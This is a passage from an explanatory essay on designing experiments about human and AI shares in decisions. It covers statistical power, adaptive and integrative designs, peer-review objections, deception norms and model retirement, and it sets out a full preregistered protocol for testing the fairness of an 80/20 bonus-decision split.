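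Flexible curves such as splines, which join short curved pieces, avoid the quadratic's fixed shape. Simonsohn considers them better for displaying data than for testing, because the researcher chooses how much to smooth, and a peak may appear at one setting and disappear at another. With only six shares, a spline also has only six averages to fit.

### Smooth averages from abrupt preferences

The average response curve can be smooth even when each participant's rating changes abruptly. Suppose three quarters of participants rate a decision 6 when the human share is above some personal limit and 4 when it is below. The other quarter do the opposite, rating it 4 above their limit and 6 below. In both groups, a fifth of people switch between each pair of neighbouring shares.

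| Average rating | 100% human | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who prefer humans | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Those who prefer machines | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Everyone | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

The average rating changes in a straight line with the human share, even though each participant's rating changes abruptly. When the human share drops from 80 to 60 percent, the average falls by 0.2 points because 15 percent of participants lower their rating by two points, 5 percent raise it by two, and 80 percent don't change it.

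Researchers can see these individual patterns only if each person rates several shares, preferably more than once each so that a careless answer doesn't look like a switch. Researchers who expect particular groups to differ, as the four groups of managers did, can also compare the groups' curves, but this requires more participants. With two equally large groups, detecting a 0.15-point difference between them in the effect of a share takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of that size.

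### Adaptive designs and many tasks

A fixed design spreads participants evenly over the planned shares, while an adaptive design uses early results to assign later participants. With 3,000 people and six shares, a fixed design has 500 people per share and can detect a difference of 0.27 points. An adaptive design might first test 250 people at each share, then divide the other 1,500 between the fully human condition and the two most promising mixtures. Each of these three conditions would then have 750 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.22 points in an ordinary comparison.

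That gain shrinks somewhat after correcting for the choice of promising shares, whose early results may be due to luck. Researchers therefore have to put the rules for adapting in the plan before data collection starts. They should also run the fully human condition in both stages, because opinions of AI may change between them.

Neither design shows whether a curve measured on loan applications also holds for hiring or medical diagnosis. Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, propose integrative experiments, in which researchers list all the ways a study could vary and sample from the combinations. For shared decisions, the features that vary could include the task, the machine's accuracy and who decides first. Eight features with two settings each give 256 combinations, and 20 give more than a million. Researchers can sample at random,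 which avoids favouring the combinations that current theories emphasise, or use an algorithm to pick the most informative ones to test next.

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran such an experiment with 7,100 people. In these games, players contribute to a common fund, and in some versions they can pay to punish one another. The researchers varied 14 features across 360 conditions. They ran 320 conditions once each to find patterns, then tested their predictions on 40 new ones, each run repeatedly. In the first 320 conditions, punishment lowered the groups' efficiency, a measure of their earnings, by 11 percent on average. But its effect ranged from a 44 percent loss to a 43 percent gain, depending on the game. A statistical model predicted the results of the new conditions better than any of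 553 human forecasters, including 53 academics.

The same approach could show where a 20 percent machine share helps and where it hurts. Suppose its effect on fairness varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and that 1,680 people rate each of two shares. If they all judge one task, the standard error for the average effect across tasks is 0.21 points. Spreading the same people over 20 randomly chosen tasks reduces it to 0.07. Each task would then have only 84 people per share, and the standard error for the effect in that task would be 0.24 points. A study of this size could therefore estimate the average effect across tasks, but not the shape of the curve for any one task.

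## What would a publishable 80/20 experiment look like?

A study can test the right shares on enough people and still fail peer review. The manuscript of the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues originally included experiments as well. The referees' reports, which Nature Human Behaviour published in its *Peer Review Information*, show why the researchers dropped them.

### What the referees wanted

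The first version reviewed 25 papers and described two experiments in which people wrote code for web pages with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. In May 2023 the journal rejected this version but invited a revision.

One referee thought that a single task and a single AI system were too narrow a basis for general conclusions. The same referee found the rule that 80 percent of submissions had to be correct arbitrary, and asked how many participants had failed. Another complained that the experiments didn't explain why or when working with AI helps, and would have preferred the meta-analysis to identify likely causes and an experiment to test them. A third argued that people stay involved in high-stakes decisions mainly to prevent rare but serious errors, which a measure of average performance misses. This referee noted that an error rate of 0.1 percent can cripple a software system.

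The editors asked Vaccaro and colleagues to repeat the experiments with at least one other task. Vaccaro and colleagues instead cut the experiments and expanded the meta-analysis to 74 papers. They also analysed which features of a study were associated with better results, and suggested that future research weight errors by how serious their consequences are. They adopted the terms "augmentation" and "synergy" in the second round of review, after a referee objected to calling an improvement on unaided humans "weak synergy" when the AI's performance had not improved. The journal asked for the final files in August 2024.

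These objections come from four referees on one paper, and other journals may judge differently. But a researcher whose whole paper is an experiment can't answer them by cutting the experiment, so the design needs more than one task, a reason for each share and cutoff, a condition that tests an explanation, and a separate count of serious errors.

### Do participants know what a good decision is?

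Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, raise a problem that the referees did not mention. They argue that researchers can conclude that participants decided badly only if the participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know their options, how the researchers will score their decisions, and enough about the cases and the AI to judge how likely each outcome is. Of 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition.

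Suppose a bank's AI correctly classifies 80 percent of the applicants who would repay and 80 percent of those who would default, and it recommends refusing a loan. If half of all applicants would default, this one has an 80 percent chance of defaulting, and the officer should refuse. If only 5 percent would default, the chance is 17 percent, and an officer who wants to be right as often as possible should approve. An officer who doesn't know the default rate can't tell which situation applies, so overriding the AI isn't evidence of bias.

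The best decision also depends on how errors are scored. If a default costs the bank five times as much as turning away a good customer, refusing the loan is slightly better even when the chance of default is 17 percent. Yet 25 of the 39 studies judged participants by a different rule from the one that determined their pay.

Hullman and colleagues argue that when a task's goal is vague, participants guess at different goals, and researchers can't tell differences in their guesses from differences in their skill. This is convincing for claims about bias, although some researchers might reply that a vague task is more realistic because real officers also work with vague goals. A randomised experiment can still show that a condition changes decisions without giving participants a clear goal. The requirement also doesn't apply to fairness ratings, which have no correct answer.

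### Deception and simulated AI

Inventing the AI's decisions would make the experiment easier to run but would rule out some journals. *Experimental Economics* considers only studies that pay participants based on their choices or results and do not deceive them, according to its *About this journal*. Authors must also submit the instructions participants received.

Charness, Samek and van de Ven (2021), in *What is considered deception in experimental economics?*, give two main reasons for the norm against deception. Deceiving people may be wrong in itself, and people who expect deception may stop believing instructions, including those of other researchers. In their survey, experimental economists rated seven questionable practices from 1 (not deceptive) to 7 (extremely deceptive). They gave the highest rating, 5.33, to using actors or computers that follow a script without telling participants.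 Students rated the same practice 4.20. The economists' second-highest rating, 4.78, was for relying on participants to misread the instructions, for instance by calling a draw "random" when its odds are 75 to 25 and participants will assume they are even. An experiment that uses a lottery should therefore state the odds in numbers.

Charness and colleagues think a complete ban on borderline practices may be too strict. They cite four conditions under which deception might be acceptable: it causes no unusual harm, the study would be extremely difficult without it, participants learn the truth afterwards, and the study is valuable enough. An experiment that varies how much the human and the AI each contribute would probably fail the second condition, because real AI systems are cheap and easy to use.

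Other fields are more permissive. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants made moral decisions alongside an "autonomous AI" that was really a set of recordings triggered by a member of the research team. With an ethics committee's approval, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) misled people about AI support, then told them the truth and let them withdraw. But simulating the AI can also keep a study out of later meta-analyses. The 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues excluded "Wizard-of-Oz" studies, in which a person secretly plays the machine.

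A milder practice is to record a real AI's outputs in advance and present them as live, as in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026). Everyone in a condition then sees the same outputs. Researchers can keep that benefit and be honest by telling participants that the AI made its decisions earlier.

### When the AI disappears before publication

An AI model can be retired before a study that used it gets through peer review. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 20,575 papers on language technology that used commercial models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6 percent relied on at least one version that its provider had retired or scheduled for retirement, and 34.3 percent relied on one that had already been shut down. Only 14 percent of mentions of these models identified the exact version. In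 a smaller project, *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), ten of the fifteen models named were unavailable by 17 August 2026.

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends reporting the model's exact version, the prompt, the settings and, if the model was accessed online, the date. Because a language model may not give the same output twice, it also recommends judging a replication by whether its results fall within margins set in advance. For an experiment on shares, researchers should also publish every decision the AI made. Others can then reanalyse the results after the model is no longer available, and run a newer model on the same cases to see how many decisions would change.

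To be useful to later reviews, a paper should report the average result, the standard deviation and the number of participants in each condition. Both meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues needed these figures. For the 2024 analysis, the team wrote to authors whose papers lacked them, read some values off graphs when nobody replied, and left out studies for which they still couldn't calculate an effect. Papers should also report how the AI performed alone, which any test for synergy requires. They should give the number of cases too, because some studies estimated accuracy from 15 cases and others from 500.

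### A complete protocol

The following design tests the hypothesis that workers find the procedure for setting their bonus less fair when an AI has a 20 percent chance of deciding it than when a human always decides. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's vignettes, adding an algorithm made procedures seem fairer, but a human official still decided every case. Here the AI replaces the human one time in five, so it is more likely to make the procedure seem less fair. The test is two-sided because the effect could go the other way.

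| Condition | Who decides the bonus | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | One reviewer, always | 1,500 |
| 80/20 with AI | Reviewer 80 times in 100, AI 20 | 1,500 |
| 80/20 with a second human | First reviewer 80 times in 100, second reviewer 20 | 1,500 |
| 50/50 | Reviewer 50 times in 100, AI 50 | 600 |
| 20/80 | Reviewer 20 times in 100, AI 80 | 600 |
| 0/100 | AI, always | 600 |

The 80/20 split is the one under test. At 50/50 neither party has a majority, and 20/80 shows whether workers care about keeping a small chance of a human decision. The study runs as follows:

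1. Each worker completes a 15-minute job for a fee of $3. A third summarise a report, a third answer a customer's complaint, and a third describe a photograph for blind readers. They know that they can earn a $2 bonus if their work covers at least eight of ten listed points, and that they will learn who decides once they have finished.
2. A computer assigns each worker to a condition at random and explains the procedure. In the 80/20 condition with AI, workers read that a reviewer decides 80 of every 100 bonuses and an AI decides the other 20, and that a lottery determines which.
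3. Workers rate the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. They then choose whether to accept a second paid job under the same procedure.
4. Two reviewers and the AI separately assess every piece of work, whatever the condition. The consent form tells all workers that both people and software will assess their work for research.
5. The lottery picks whose decision takes effect, and workers receive the verdict and any bonus.

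Workers finish the job before they learn their condition, so the condition can't affect the quality of their work or make them quit partway through. They also give their ratings before they learn the verdict, because people who have just lost $2 may judge any procedure harshly.

The reviewers don't know the odds that their decision on any piece of work will take effect, and the researchers pay them for every decision either way. They therefore have no reason to take less care when their share is small. They work on supervised computers, because a reviewer who pasted the text into a chatbot would give part of the human share to a machine.

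To meet Hullman and colleagues' standard, the researchers use a pilot study to tell the reviewers what proportion of the work qualifies. The reviewers start with a fixed sum and lose 5 cents for each undeserved bonus they pay and 10 cents for each deserved bonus they refuse. They should therefore pay the bonus whenever the chance that the work qualifies is above one in three. The researchers use the same costs to score both the reviewers and the AI.

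The AI is an open-weight model, so researchers can download it, run it on their own computers and archive the exact version. In the pilot, they adjust its cutoff until it makes each kind of error about as often as the reviewers. They tell workers how accurate each possible decision-maker was. The results will apply to an AI that is as good as the reviewers, though a real employer might use a better one.

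### Outcomes and exclusions

The main outcome is the fairness rating. The main contrast is the average rating at 80/20 with AI minus the average at 100/0. A second contrast compares 80/20 with AI to 80/20 with a second human, to separate the effect of using AI from the effect of sharing the decision.

The secondary outcome is whether workers accept the second job. Unlike a rating, this choice has money at stake, which should help with journals that require incentives. If about half of workers accept, the study could detect a difference of roughly five percentage points between two of the larger conditions.

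Three experts with no time limit decide whether each piece that a reviewer or the AI refused deserved the bonus. They count refusals of perfect work separately. If the reviewers refused 2 of every 1,000 perfect pieces and the AI refused 7, an 80/20 lottery would produce 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3 refusals per 1,000. The third referee was concerned that two parties with the same overall accuracy could refuse perfect work at different rates.

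Before assigning workers to conditions, the researchers exclude blank submissions, duplicate accounts and people who fail an attention check. Everyone they assign stays in the main analysis. They also ask a question to check whether workers understood how many bonuses in 100 the AI would decide. Some odds are harder to grasp than others, so removing the workers who answered wrongly would take different kinds of people out of different conditions. The researchers can leave these workers out of a secondary analysis to see whether the result changes.

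### Registration and analysis

The researchers register the hypothesis, both contrasts, the exclusions, the sample sizes and the analysis code before the first worker starts. Participants could find a public plan, so Agarwal and colleagues hid the design in the registry entry for their fact-checking experiment until later. Experimental Economics publishes Registered Reports, for which referees assess the plan before the researchers collect data. This format suits the study because finding no meaningful difference would be as informative as finding one.

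The smallest difference that counts as meaningful is 0.2 points. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found a gap of 0.25 between a human alone and a machine alone, so a finding of equivalence would rule out a loss as large as the one from full automation in their study. A regression compares the conditions while adjusting for the type of job, and the significance threshold for each of the two contrasts is 2.5 percent instead of 5.

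If ratings vary as much as in that study, an observed gap of at least 0.13 points counts as a difference, one below 0.09 counts as equivalence, and anything in between is inconclusive. If sharing the decision lowers fairness ratings by 0.2 points, whether the partner is an AI or a human, the experiment needs 1,500 workers in each of the three main conditions to have about an 80 percent chance of reaching the right conclusion on both contrasts. The smaller conditions help to show the shape of the response curve, but each can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.21 points or more from 100/0.

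Comparing the 80/20 conditions with the 100/0 condition still wouldn't separate a dislike of sharing from a dislike of lotteries, because both 80/20 conditions use a lottery and the 100/0 condition doesn't. The comparison between the AI and the second human doesn't have this problem.

Suppose the averages are 5.00 for one reviewer alone, 4.75 for a reviewer with an AI partner, and 4.78 for a reviewer with a second human. The 0.25 gap between the reviewer alone and the reviewer with an AI counts as a difference, and the 0.03 gap between the two kinds of partner counts as equivalence. This result matches the first row of the table.

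| 80/20 with AI, compared with one reviewer | 80/20 with AI, compared with 80/20 with a second human | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Less fair | Equivalent | Workers object to sharing by lottery, whoever the partner is. The machine is not the cause. |
| Less fair | Less fair | Workers object to the machine. Comparing the two all-human conditions shows whether they also object to sharing. |
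| Less fair | Inconclusive | The AI's 20 percent share lowers fairness, but the cause could be the machine or the sharing. |
| Equivalent | Equivalent | An AI as accurate as the reviewers can decide 20 percent of bonuses without a meaningful loss of fairness. |
| Equivalent | Less fair | Workers value a second human, and an AI doesn't give them the same benefit. |
| Fairer | Equivalent | Workers like having a second possible decision-maker, human or machine. |
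| Fairer | Fairer | Workers welcome the AI itself. |
| Inconclusive | Any result | The study doesn't settle the main hypothesis, and a larger one is needed. |
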